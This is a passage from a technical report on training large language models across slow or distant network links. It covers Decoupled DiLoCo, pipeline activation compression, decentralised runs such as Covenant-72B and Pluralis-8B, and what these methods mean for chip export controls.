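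The grace period made a large difference when the learners ran at different speeds. Four learners ran on one type of TPU and four on another, with random delays added to an 18 percent gap between the slowest and fastest. (The chips are v5e and v5p in the paper's text but v6e and v5p in its table caption.) With a quorum of all eight learners, useful work took up 84 percent of the time, and the two-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on vision tests. With a quorum of one and no grace period, useful time rose to 100 percent but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the grace period kept useful time at 100 percent and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

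This matters for export controls because it suggests that a developer could add older or slower chips to a run as separate learners without slowing down the fast ones. Each learner would still need enough fast links for its own copy of the model.

To test resilience, the researchers simulated far more chips than they had. A program generated a schedule of random failures, and whenever a simulated chip failed, they removed the matching share of the training batch from the real run. The quality scores therefore come from real training, but the useful-time figures are simulated. The table gives the percentage of the cluster's time spent on useful work if each chip fails once a year.

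| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism that stops at each failure | 72 | 27 | 18 |
| Data parallelism that continues with fewer chips | 88 | 58 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98 | 88 | 80 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99 | 93 | 86 |

With 1.2 million chips, eight learners achieved 88 percent, against 58 percent for the stronger version of data parallelism, so the same work would take about a third less time. Each learner has 150,000 chips and a failure interrupts only one learner, so the system does as well as a data-parallel cluster of 150,000 chips. The gap depends on the failure rate, which the researchers describe as aggressive, and on the cluster size, which they chose arbitrarily; in a cluster of 150,000 chips, the gap is ten percentage points.

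Decoupled DiLoCo barely changed model quality. A five-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens, with failures at the 1.2-million-chip rate, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for data parallelism. The next table compares the two methods' average scores without failures at several model sizes, given as data parallelism / Decoupled DiLoCo. The mixture-of-experts model uses 2.8 billion parameters per token.

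| Model | Training tokens | Text tests | Vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| Dense, 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper describes these results as a match, which is fair for text, but all three dense models did slightly worse on vision. More training may close the gap. With the two-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on both text (64.9 against 64.5) and vision (52.1 against 50.6). The mixture-of-experts result was less predictable, because training has to spread tokens evenly among the experts and each learner can balance only its own tokens. A larger mixture of experts, with 3.8 billion active parameters,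 also performed about as well as data parallelism.

Because learners can join and leave, the system can also use chips that are free only part of the time. In one test on a two-billion-parameter model, the number of learners rose from four to 16 during simulated periods of spare capacity. With the same total computation in every run, training took 62 percent as long as it did with four learners throughout, while data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80 percent as long.

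Decoupled DiLoCo needs faster links than Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100, because it synchronises each fragment every 24 steps. At four bits, the 70-billion-parameter example would average about 1.2 Gbit/s. For a five-billion-parameter model in eight data centres with one-second steps, the researchers estimate that chips would calculate 95 percent of the time with 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. This estimate also comes from a simulation, and Google DeepMind (2026) labels the bandwidth and useful-time charts in its announcement as simulated. The announcement also describes a real run of a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

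### Newer methods and the problem of old updates

When replicas keep training during an exchange, the average they receive is based on an earlier version of the model. Researchers call this staleness, and much of the work later in 2026 tries to limit its harm. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) proposes replacing Decoupled DiLoCo's outer optimiser with one that accounts for the age of each update. *HeLoCo* (2026) addresses asynchronous training where both the data and the hardware differ between replicas.

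*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) mixes the replicas' parameters only approximately, so the replicas don't agree exactly. Much of this mixing happens while they train, but they still have to pause to mix their latest changes. In its experiments, the chips spent much more of their time calculating, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo, though how closely they matched it varied by setting.

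*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) allows the exchange to last as long as a whole round of local steps. Among earlier methods that allowed this, Delayed DiLoCo applies the previous round's average, which slows learning. In Eager DiLoCo, each replica replaces its own old contribution to that average with its latest one, so the replicas apply different updates and can drift apart.

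LACCO replicas alternate between training from two copies of the shared model. While they train from the first copy, they receive the averaged changes from their last turn on the second and use them to prepare its next version. While they train from that version, they receive the changes from the first copy and combine both sets to update the first. Every replica applies the same updates, so each shared copy stays identical across replicas. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues proved that the method converges when replicas use plain SGD for their local steps. In language-model tests with AdamW, they report a lower loss than Delayed or Eager DiLoCo, but they tested only up to 500 million parameters and 16 replicas, and the method does not yet handle slow or failed replicas.

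## Splitting one model across slow links

The methods described so far reduce traffic between replicas but not within them. They assume that some group of chips with fast links can hold a whole copy of the model. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a 107-billion-parameter model on 40 GB A800 GPUs with OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, but ran out of memory because OpenDiLoCo needs the full model to fit on one GPU.

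The condition matters for the 2022 rule because the chip-to-chip link is used inside a replica. If the chips that share one model could also work over slow links, a limit on chip-to-chip speed would do very little to slow training. Developers already split models over the server network, as DeepSeek did with the 16 pipeline stages of DeepSeek-V3. Several research groups are now trying to split them over internet connections, which are 200 to 1,000 times slower than a 200 Gbit/s server port.

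### What crosses a pipeline boundary

Most of this work uses pipeline parallelism. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) explained why this method can tolerate slower links as its stages grow. If each stage multiplies its input by an n × n matrix, the arithmetic grows with n³, but the output it must send grows only with n². Doubling n gives the stage eight times as much arithmetic and four times as much data to send, so the link can be half as fast relative to the chip. They call this the square-cube law.

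In the 70-billion-parameter example, each of the two pipeline stages runs on eight A100s and sends the other 0.8 GB per ten-second step, or about 0.63 Gbit/s each way. In principle, the stages could be in different cities, connected at 1 Gbit/s without compression, although each would still need NVLink among its eight GPUs for tensor parallelism.

A developer could also drop tensor parallelism and give each of the 16 chips its own stage of five layers. Each boundary would still carry 0.63 Gbit/s, but a chip in the middle of the pipeline has two neighbours, so it would send and receive about 1.26 Gbit/s. That is more than many internet connections offer but less than 1 percent of a 200 Gbit/s server port, and NVLink would go unused. But the longer pipeline would need more micro-batches in progress at once to keep every chip busy, and more memory to hold them.

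The square-cube law assumes that each stage grows with the model. But a chip with a full memory holds the same number of parameters however big the model is, so its arithmetic per token stays about the same. A wider model still sends more numbers per token across every boundary. Going from a hidden size of 5,120 to 10,240 on the same chips would double the traffic per unit of arithmetic. Larger models therefore make better use of slow links only if each stage also gets more memory, from bigger chips or from more chips with fast links between them.

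Ryabinin and colleagues built a system, also called SWARM, for cheap and unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and a program that needs no GPU sends each micro-batch to one machine per stage, favouring whichever has been fastest. If a machine drops out, the program uses another copy, and machines can move to a stage that is falling behind. With this system and eight-bit compression, they trained a language model on low-power T4 GPUs with network speeds below 200 Mbit/s. The model had one billion parameters but reused its layers; without reuse, it would have had about 13 billion. The reuse made the test easier than an ordinary 13-billion-parameter run, because a chip could do a lot of arithmetic with few parameters in memory.

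### Why errors in activations do more damage

Without reused layers or large stages, the uncompressed traffic is too much for an internet connection. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) compare data-centre links of about 300 Gbit/s with internet connections of about 1 Gbit/s, which suggests compressing activations 300-fold. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 300 times for links of 50 to 200 Mbit/s. Matching a data centre's transfer times would take this much compression, but training can work with less because chips can calculate while data is in transit. Aboudib and colleagues call their figure a rough upper bound.

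Compression that works for gradients works much less well for the activations passed between pipeline stages. In data parallelism, each replica computes its gradient separately, so the compression errors partly average out. A pipeline stage instead uses the compressed activation directly as its input. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* that the distortion then passes through all the later layers and into the gradients on the backward pass, and that every further boundary adds more. *Clapping* (2025) makes the same argument.

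Error feedback, which makes heavy gradient compression workable by sending the omitted part later, doesn't work well for activations either. An unsent change to a parameter is still useful in the next round, but the unsent part of an activation describes text that the next stage has already processed. This is probably why *Activations and Gradients Compression for Model-Parallel Training* (2024) found that error feedback did not help when applied to both activations and the gradients sent back. In those experiments, sending only the largest 10 percent of values was the most severe sparsification that did no harm.

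Findings differ on how redundant activations are. *Does compressing activations help model parallel training?* (2023) reports that, unlike gradients, activations can't be summarised well by a small number of directions. Janson and colleagues found that they can in a 150-million-parameter model, once the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model) are subtracted. About 250 of the 1,024 directions then held 99 percent of the signal. The subtraction may explain much of the difference between the two findings. It adds almost no overhead, because the receiving stage can look up the embeddings itself if it knows which tokens it is working on.

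### Sending a hundredth of the numbers

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into the model. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total passed up through the layers. *Subspace Networks* restricts every layer's output to a small set of shared directions, so the total, minus the embeddings, is also a combination of those directions. With 50 directions, a stage sends 50 numbers per token instead of several thousand, and the next stage can rebuild the activation exactly.

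Transmission loses no information, but the restriction changes the model, which may then learn less well. Ramasinghe and colleagues report up to 100 times less traffic over links as slow as 80 Mbit/s, with convergence matching that in a data centre with 100 Gbit/s connections. Janson and colleagues found that the restricted model did substantially worse than the ordinary one when both were trained on the same amount of text. They instead let each boundary learn its own directions, and stayed within about 0.08 of the uncompressed loss at 16-fold compression on the 150-million-parameter model. On downstream tests of models with up to one billion parameters, they report results within 1 percent of uncompressed training.

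Aboudib and colleagues put a small compressing network at the end of one stage and an expanding one at the start of the next, and train both with the rest of the model. A few coordinates of the running total pass through uncompressed, which keeps training stable. They report 128-fold compression without significant loss of convergence. *IOTA* describes the same ratio on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but for at most 400 million tokens of training, about 1 percent of what the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for. The compression is 64-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers that most developers send, because the reported ratio is relative to 32-bit numbers.

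Aboudib and colleagues found that models trained with Muon compress less well than models trained with AdamW, because their activations spread over more directions. Muon also trained faster in their tests, but they chose AdamW as the baseline to match. A developer who needs heavy compression may therefore have to give up the faster optimiser, and a comparison with AdamW doesn't measure that loss of speed.

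### Combining split replicas with DiLoCo

A developer with many small sites would need to split each replica and also synchronise the replicas rarely. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*. They used SparseLoCo with eight replicas that synchronised every 50 steps. They split each replica into four pipeline stages and compressed the activations with a simplified version of Subspace Networks. In some runs, half the replicas sent uncompressed activations, as replicas in well-connected data centres could. The table gives the loss of a 512-million-parameter model after ten billion tokens.

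| Compression of activations | Loss, all replicas compressed | Loss, half compressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 8-fold | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| 24-fold | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| 96-fold | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 768-fold | 3.07 | 3.00 |

At 96-fold compression, close to the ratio Ramasinghe and colleagues claim, the loss is 8 percent higher. Ordinary data-parallel training with 8-fold compression also did 2.2 percent worse, so infrequent synchronisation isn't the main cause. Janson and Belilovsky also took part in this study, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation of their own result.

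More training can make up for some of this penalty. With 20 percent more text, the half-compressed version at 8-fold reached 2.75, almost the uncompressed figure, and the fully compressed one reached 2.78. A developer with idle chips behind slow links might accept that trade. However, the penalty at 8-fold rose with model size, from 2.3 percent at 178 million parameters to 3.8 percent at 512 million and 5.9 percent at one billion. The largest test used fewer replicas and shorter texts, so the trend may not be real, but these results give no evidence that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

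Obeidi and colleagues also simulated a 70-billion-parameter model in four stages. With 8-fold compression and links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, the chips spent more than 97 percent of their time calculating. The speed result looks sound because it fits the arithmetic above, where 0.63 Gbit/s divided by eight is about 80 Mbit/s. But nobody trained a model of that size to test its quality.

DiLoCoX tests an easier setup with a much larger model. Qi and colleagues, from China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs, trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 A800s. They divided it into pipeline stages but kept each replica's stages inside one cluster, and limited only the traffic between replicas to 1 Gbit/s. The replicas took about 125 local steps between exchanges, compressed the changes they sent and kept training during the exchange.

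This setup processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for averaging gradients at every step over the same link. That is a 357-fold speedup, but over a method nobody would choose for training on a 1 Gbit/s link. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the chips ran at only about 5 percent of their rated speed, so something other than the slow link was probably limiting them. After 4,000 steps the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it corresponds to a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49, and both models were still early in training.

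### An 8.6-billion-parameter pipeline over the internet

The best evidence that a split model can train over real internet connections is Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained between May and June 2026 (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The model has 8.6 billion parameters split into seven pipeline stages. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, at most about 60 at a time. Most had consumer graphics cards, and each needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

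Compression was unavoidable here because the activations for one text of 4,096 tokens take up 671 megabits at 32-bit precision. Sending them at 200 Mbit/s takes 3.4 seconds, while a machine in the middle of the pipeline needed about 0.28 seconds to compute its part. Avraham and colleagues therefore used a version of Subspace Networks that cuts the traffic 100-fold. Copies of the same stage trained independently and averaged 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background. Because the copies diverged between averaging rounds, each micro-batch had to make its backward pass through the same machines as its forward pass. In a smaller test, using other copies for the backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher.

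The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. That is 63 percent of what a cluster of H100s achieves per unit of rated computing power on a model of similar size, so the same speed took about 1.6 times as much rated computing power. Contributors' chips in the middle stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare machines there in case others left. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s minimum made no difference. Machines with longer network delays did less work, though they also tended to have weaker graphics cards.

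Two features of the run limit what we can conclude from it. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own well-connected machines, about 30 percent of the total computing power, and kept four of its machines in every other stage. The centralised run it used for comparison also had the same compression. That run's loss was slightly lower, and the difference is a fair measure of the harm done by unreliable machines and partial averaging, but it doesn't show how much better an ordinary uncompressed model would have been. Training Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

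### Blocks that learn without passing anything back

A more radical approach eliminates the traffic between stages. In ordinary training, an early layer can't learn until the error signal has come back through all the later ones. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block of layers its own goal instead. Each block receives the preceding text and a scrambled version of the correct next token, and learns to recover the token. The scrambling gets lighter from the first blocks to the last. To use the finished model, a developer runs pure noise through the blocks in order.

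During training, each machine holds one block and sends only its updated parameters to a coordinator, once per round. In one run, three machines on the public internet exchanged 15.22 GB over 12 rounds of 300 steps, or about 0.2 GB each way per machine per round. A 1 Gbit/s connection carries that in under two seconds. The loss fell from 5.58 to 1.81, but the run was too short to compare with an ordinary model. In simulations, late updates did little harm as long as most arrived on time. The loss was 1.91 whether all the updates or only 86 percent were on time, but it rose to 2.29 when 22 percent were.

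The best model, trained on one GPU, reached a loss of 1.359 in predicting Wikipedia text byte by byte, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary transformer. The model had only 12 layers and about 40 million parameters. Toth and Oprisa work for the company developing the method, and at least one of their claims is hard to follow. They write that a machine needs about 500 times less optimiser memory than the full model would, but the model had only three blocks.

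Their experiments also suggest a limit to how finely one can split a model this way. With 12 layers, three blocks of four layers reached a loss of 2.20 in a short run, and 12 blocks of one layer reached 2.73. Each block has to be capable enough to make a decent prediction on its own. In a large model, that could require blocks too big for one chip, and each block would again need fast links between its chips.

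### Why tensor parallelism stays on fast links

None of these systems uses tensor parallelism over a slow link. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each A100 sends 220 GB of activations per ten-second step to the chips that share its layers, which would take 29 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Even with 100-fold compression it would take about 18 seconds, and the chips mostly can't calculate while they wait. Compression also wouldn't shorten the time signals take to travel between sites, which adds up across the 320 exchanges for every micro-batch, and it would introduce errors several times in every layer instead of once per stage.

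Ryabinin and colleagues estimated that splitting layers over a 500 Mbit/s link would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, far wider than the 8,192 units in the example. Expert parallelism has a similar problem, because every expert layer needs four exchanges per micro-batch. The usual response is to avoid both methods over slow links. Avraham and colleagues, for example, used only pipeline and data parallelism.

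### How far this evidence lags behind DiLoCo's

Research on splitting models over slow links is years behind research on DiLoCo. Several groups have tested DiLoCo independently, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) finds that its advantage over data parallelism grows with model size. Companies have used methods descended from DiLoCo to train models of up to 72 billion parameters. There is no comparable scaling study for split models, and apart from Pluralis-8B, the quality tests cover only models of up to about one billion parameters. The strongest compression claims come from the methods' own developers, and tests by other researchers found a noticeable loss of quality. It is reasonable to believe that a model can be trained this way, but much too early to say how good a large one would be.

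### Larger memories and sparser models

Developers may not need to split models so finely in future. Training the 70-billion-parameter model requires the memory of 7 to 18 of the largest A100s, but only 2 to 5 of Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 GB each. One Blackwell Ultra could train a model of roughly 14 to 36 billion parameters, compared with 4 to 10 billion for an A100, with no traffic inside the replica. More memory also lets each pipeline stage hold more layers, which makes the square-cube law work in practice.

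Mixtures of experts help by reducing the arithmetic needed for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so training it at a given speed takes fewer chips than training the 70-billion-parameter model.

But every replica must still store all the experts. If training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 19 to 47 chips with 288 GB each, and those chips would have to exchange activations at every expert layer. Sparse models also use a slow pipeline link less efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 sends nearly as many numbers per token across a stage boundary as the 70-billion-parameter model but performs only a little over half the arithmetic, so it needs roughly 50 to 65 percent more traffic per unit of computation.

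## How far low-communication training has been scaled

Most of the DiLoCo tests described so far used models of a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, while commercial developers train models a hundred or more times larger. Google researchers have compared DiLoCo with ordinary training, using the same text and computation, on models of up to ten billion parameters. Several companies have used low-communication training on much larger models, but without a matching ordinary run for comparison.

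### What the scaling laws found

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google fitted scaling laws for DiLoCo. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using data parallelism and then DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas that synchronised every 30 steps. They tuned the learning rates and batch size in every case, which several smaller tests had not done. They then used the scaling laws to choose settings for models of four and ten billion parameters, which were too expensive to tune directly.

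The replicas divided a fixed amount of text between them, so eight replicas did no more computation in total than one. This test is stricter than the original one from 2023, in which each added replica increased the total computation. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss on unseen text was than with data parallelism.

| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
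|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

(The paper's own table puts the four-replica penalty at four billion parameters at 0.18 percent, but the losses beside it work out at 0.27.)

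With eight replicas, the penalty falls from 3.9 to 1.1 percent as the model grows about 70-fold. At any given model size, the penalty rises with the number of replicas. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all the runs, each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by about 0.8 percent, and doubling both the model size and the amount of training text lowers it by about 6.6 percent.

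The harm from extra replicas is easier to explain than the benefit of larger models. With more replicas, each one gets a smaller batch, so its gradients are noisier, and AdamW handles noisy gradients badly. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* adds that different replicas' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely fail to reinforce each other.

Charles and colleagues don't have a theory for why the penalty shrinks as models grow, but their results on batch size suggest part of the reason. Larger models work best with larger batches, especially under DiLoCo. In the fitted trend, the best total batch size grows about sevenfold between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters for DiLoCo with eight replicas, but only about threefold for data parallelism. Each replica then has a much larger batch, which makes its gradients less noisy. Larger batches also mean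 fewer steps for the same amount of text, so a developer with enough chips can finish training sooner even over fast links.

The comparison with data parallelism slightly understates the performance lost by splitting a run with DiLoCo. A single replica using DiLoCo's outer optimiser beat data parallelism at every size, although it saves no communication. A developer with fast links could use the same optimiser, so the single-replica results are the better baseline. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas were 1.5 percent worse than one replica and 1.1 percent worse than data parallelism. At ten billion, two replicas matched one exactly and four were about 0.5 percent worse.

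It is also unclear how far the improvement with size continues. With four replicas, the penalty stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters and stayed just under 0.3 percent up to ten billion. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted that training with four replicas would overtake data parallelism at around four billion parameters, but it did not. This might be because the larger models used predicted settings rather than tuned ones. The curves are also too imprecise to predict a difference this small. The curve for data parallelism gives a loss of 2.02 at ten billion parameters, about 3 percent below the actual loss, and the differences between methods are a tenth of that.

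Synchronising less often did little harm. Charles and colleagues tried values of H, the number of steps between synchronisations, from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results, possibly because the outer momentum then acts on top of AdamW's own at each step. From H = 5 upwards, the loss rose with H, but more gently for larger models. The best outer learning rate also rose with H. The researchers used the batch size and inner learning rate they had chosen for H = 30 throughout, which put the other intervals at a small disadvantage. The pattern held when they trained on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text without retuning.

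In simulations of much bigger models, training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with H set to 300 needed a link of about 13 Gbit/s to keep the chips calculating 95 percent of the time, against 324 Gbit/s with data parallelism. The 13 Gbit/s figure is for the basic method, which stops training during each exchange and sends uncompressed numbers.

This study covers at most eight replicas. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests on a two-billion-parameter model, the average score on vision tests was 36.8 with two learners and 37.6 with eight, but 33.6 with 16. Belilovsky and colleagues tested up to 96 replicas and found a loss 12 percent higher than that of data parallelism with AdamW. The controlled evidence is therefore good for training across a handful of large sites but much weaker for training across hundreds of small ones.

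### Training runs over real long-distance links

In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues at Prime Intellect published OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, and tested it on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, nearly three times the largest in the original DiLoCo paper. Later that year they used the same approach to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, over the internet on up to 14 groups of eight H100s. Each group took 100 local steps between exchanges and sent its parameter changes as eight-bit numbers.

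*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a round of INTELLECT-1 took about 38 minutes of computation followed by about 8.3 minutes of communication, so the chips were idle 18 percent of the time. If the groups averaged their changes around a ring, each sent about 19 GB per exchange, at a rate of only about 0.3 Gbit/s.

The table lists the main training runs over long-distance links. Where the developers did not report total computation, the figure is calculated as six operations per parameter per token.

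| Run | Parameters | Operations | Who held the chips | Links between groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | Internet, about 0.3 Gbit/s | Below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | Internet | Below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups of 8 B200s | Internet, probably 1 to 4 Gbit/s | Close to LLaMA-2-70B |
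| Google's regional run (2026) | 12 billion | — | Four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 60 machines at a time | Internet, at least 0.2 Gbit/s | Slightly worse than a centralised run with the same compression |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | — | Single A100s in 16 pipeline stages | Internet | About 65 percent of data-centre speed |

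Nous Research trained Consilience with DeMo, the optimiser that communicates at every step but sends very little data. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience's first published version alongside several other models, without giving them worked examples. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
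| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | Over the internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience, 40 billion | Over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| K2, 65 billion | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
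| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, a four-choice test, although its training used more than three times as much computation as LLaMA-2-7B's. The total number of operations in a decentralised run is a poor guide to the model's quality.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the strongest published result for training over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with a server of eight B200s, a recent Nvidia chip, could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each update. The organisers could not trust strangers, so a program tested each participant's changes to the model on a small sample of text, excluded those that looked poor or copied, and rewarded the rest through a blockchain.

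The replicas used SparseLoCo, the compressed method described earlier, with 30 local steps between exchanges. In every block of 4,096 parameters, each replica sent only the 64 largest changes, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages about 0.22 bits per parameter. Lidin and colleagues report that this is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits, which makes it 73 times less than sending them at the 16 bits most developers use.

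Each round had 20 minutes of calculation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were calculating 94.5 percent of the time. The connection limits that Lidin and colleagues report, 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, are too slow for this. Each participant's message was about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the messages of 19 others would take about ten minutes. The figures they quote for an earlier eight-billion-parameter run have the same problem. Both runs make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each of a server's eight GPUs. In either case a participant had nearly 1 Gbit/s for uploads and 4 Gbit/s for downloads, which is common for servers in commercial data centres but unusual in homes.

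The 94.5 percent figure is also a share of time, not of the chips' capacity. Based on the batch size and round length, each GPU averaged about 530 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of what a B200 can do at 16-bit precision.

Covenant-72B's quality scores are close to those of models trained in one place with similar or more computation. It outscored K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. After further training as a chatbot, it was the best of the three at following instructions (64.7 percent, against 45.5 for K2) but worse than K2 at grade-school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0). Lidin and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to differences in data and training recipe, and say that the comparison is not fully controlled.

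The same caveat applies to the good results. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Covenant-72B was trained mostly on DCLM, a filtered web dataset released a year later. Better text could hide a loss of quality from the training method. Measuring that loss would require training the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in one cluster. The run does show that the method works at this size with strangers joining and leaving, although progress stalled late in training until the organisers lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

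Covenant-72B kept each replica within one server instead of splitting it across slow links. Each GPU stored an eighth of the parameters and fetched the rest from the others in its server during every step, so the run relied on the kind of fast link that the 2022 rule targeted.

### The other runs

Google's run is the clearest sign that a leading developer is serious about training over slow links between its own sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the company's announcement of the method, Douillard (2026) describes the 2 to 5 Gbit/s links between the regions as within reach of existing internet connections between data centres. The announcement does not give the number of tokens or the model's scores. The speedup of more than 20 times is less impressive than it sounds, because sending the 24 GB of gradients for such a model takes 38 to 96 seconds at those speeds, and nobody would choose to do that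 at every step.

In a longer-distance test in November 2026, Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion parameters across sites 9,000 miles (about 14,500 kilometres) apart, over a 25 Gbit/s link. Light takes about 72 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre, while sending the model's gradients once at 16 bits takes about 20 seconds. How often the sites can synchronise therefore depends almost entirely on the link's capacity rather than the distance.

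Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B and is the largest test yet of splitting one model over internet connections. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes how the developer, Macrocosmos, split the 100-billion-parameter model into 16 pipeline stages on single A100s around the world. The chips ran at upwards of 30 percent of their rated speed, which is good for such a setup and about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data-centre setup. But Cruz calls it an early pretraining run, and these figures measure only speed. The main doubt about splitting a model this way is whether the compression between stages harms a model of this size, and the figures don't show that.

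### Synchronous training over fast fibre

Several companies have trained across distant sites without any low-communication method. They synchronise at every step, as in one data centre, and buy enough fibre to carry the traffic. These runs show that distance itself is not a serious obstacle, but leave open whether slow links are enough.

Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, then on the same number split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. Nvidia's software exchanged data within each site and between the sites at the same time. The gradients of a model this size total 680 GB at 16 bits each, and would take about 18 minutes to send over a 5 Gbit/s link like those in Google's regional run.

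Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has said that the network linking the company's AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to Lockwood, in *multicluster training*. That is about 100,000 times the download speed that Covenant-72B's participants probably had. Guthrie said the network enables large-scale training across regions. Mark Russinovich, another Microsoft executive, called training across data centres "inevitable" at the sizes companies are heading for.

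Developers would spread a training run across many sites to get enough electricity. In 2025 a single new site could readily draw one gigawatt from the American grid, but utilities doubted that they could supply five, let alone ten. Epoch AI's plan for a ten-gigawatt run, with a network priced at $410 million, therefore puts data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the plants would power about 3.7 million GPUs.

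Each stretch of the fibre ring would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole ring would cost only about $290 million. Installation costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself about $6,700. Switches would cost another $120 million.

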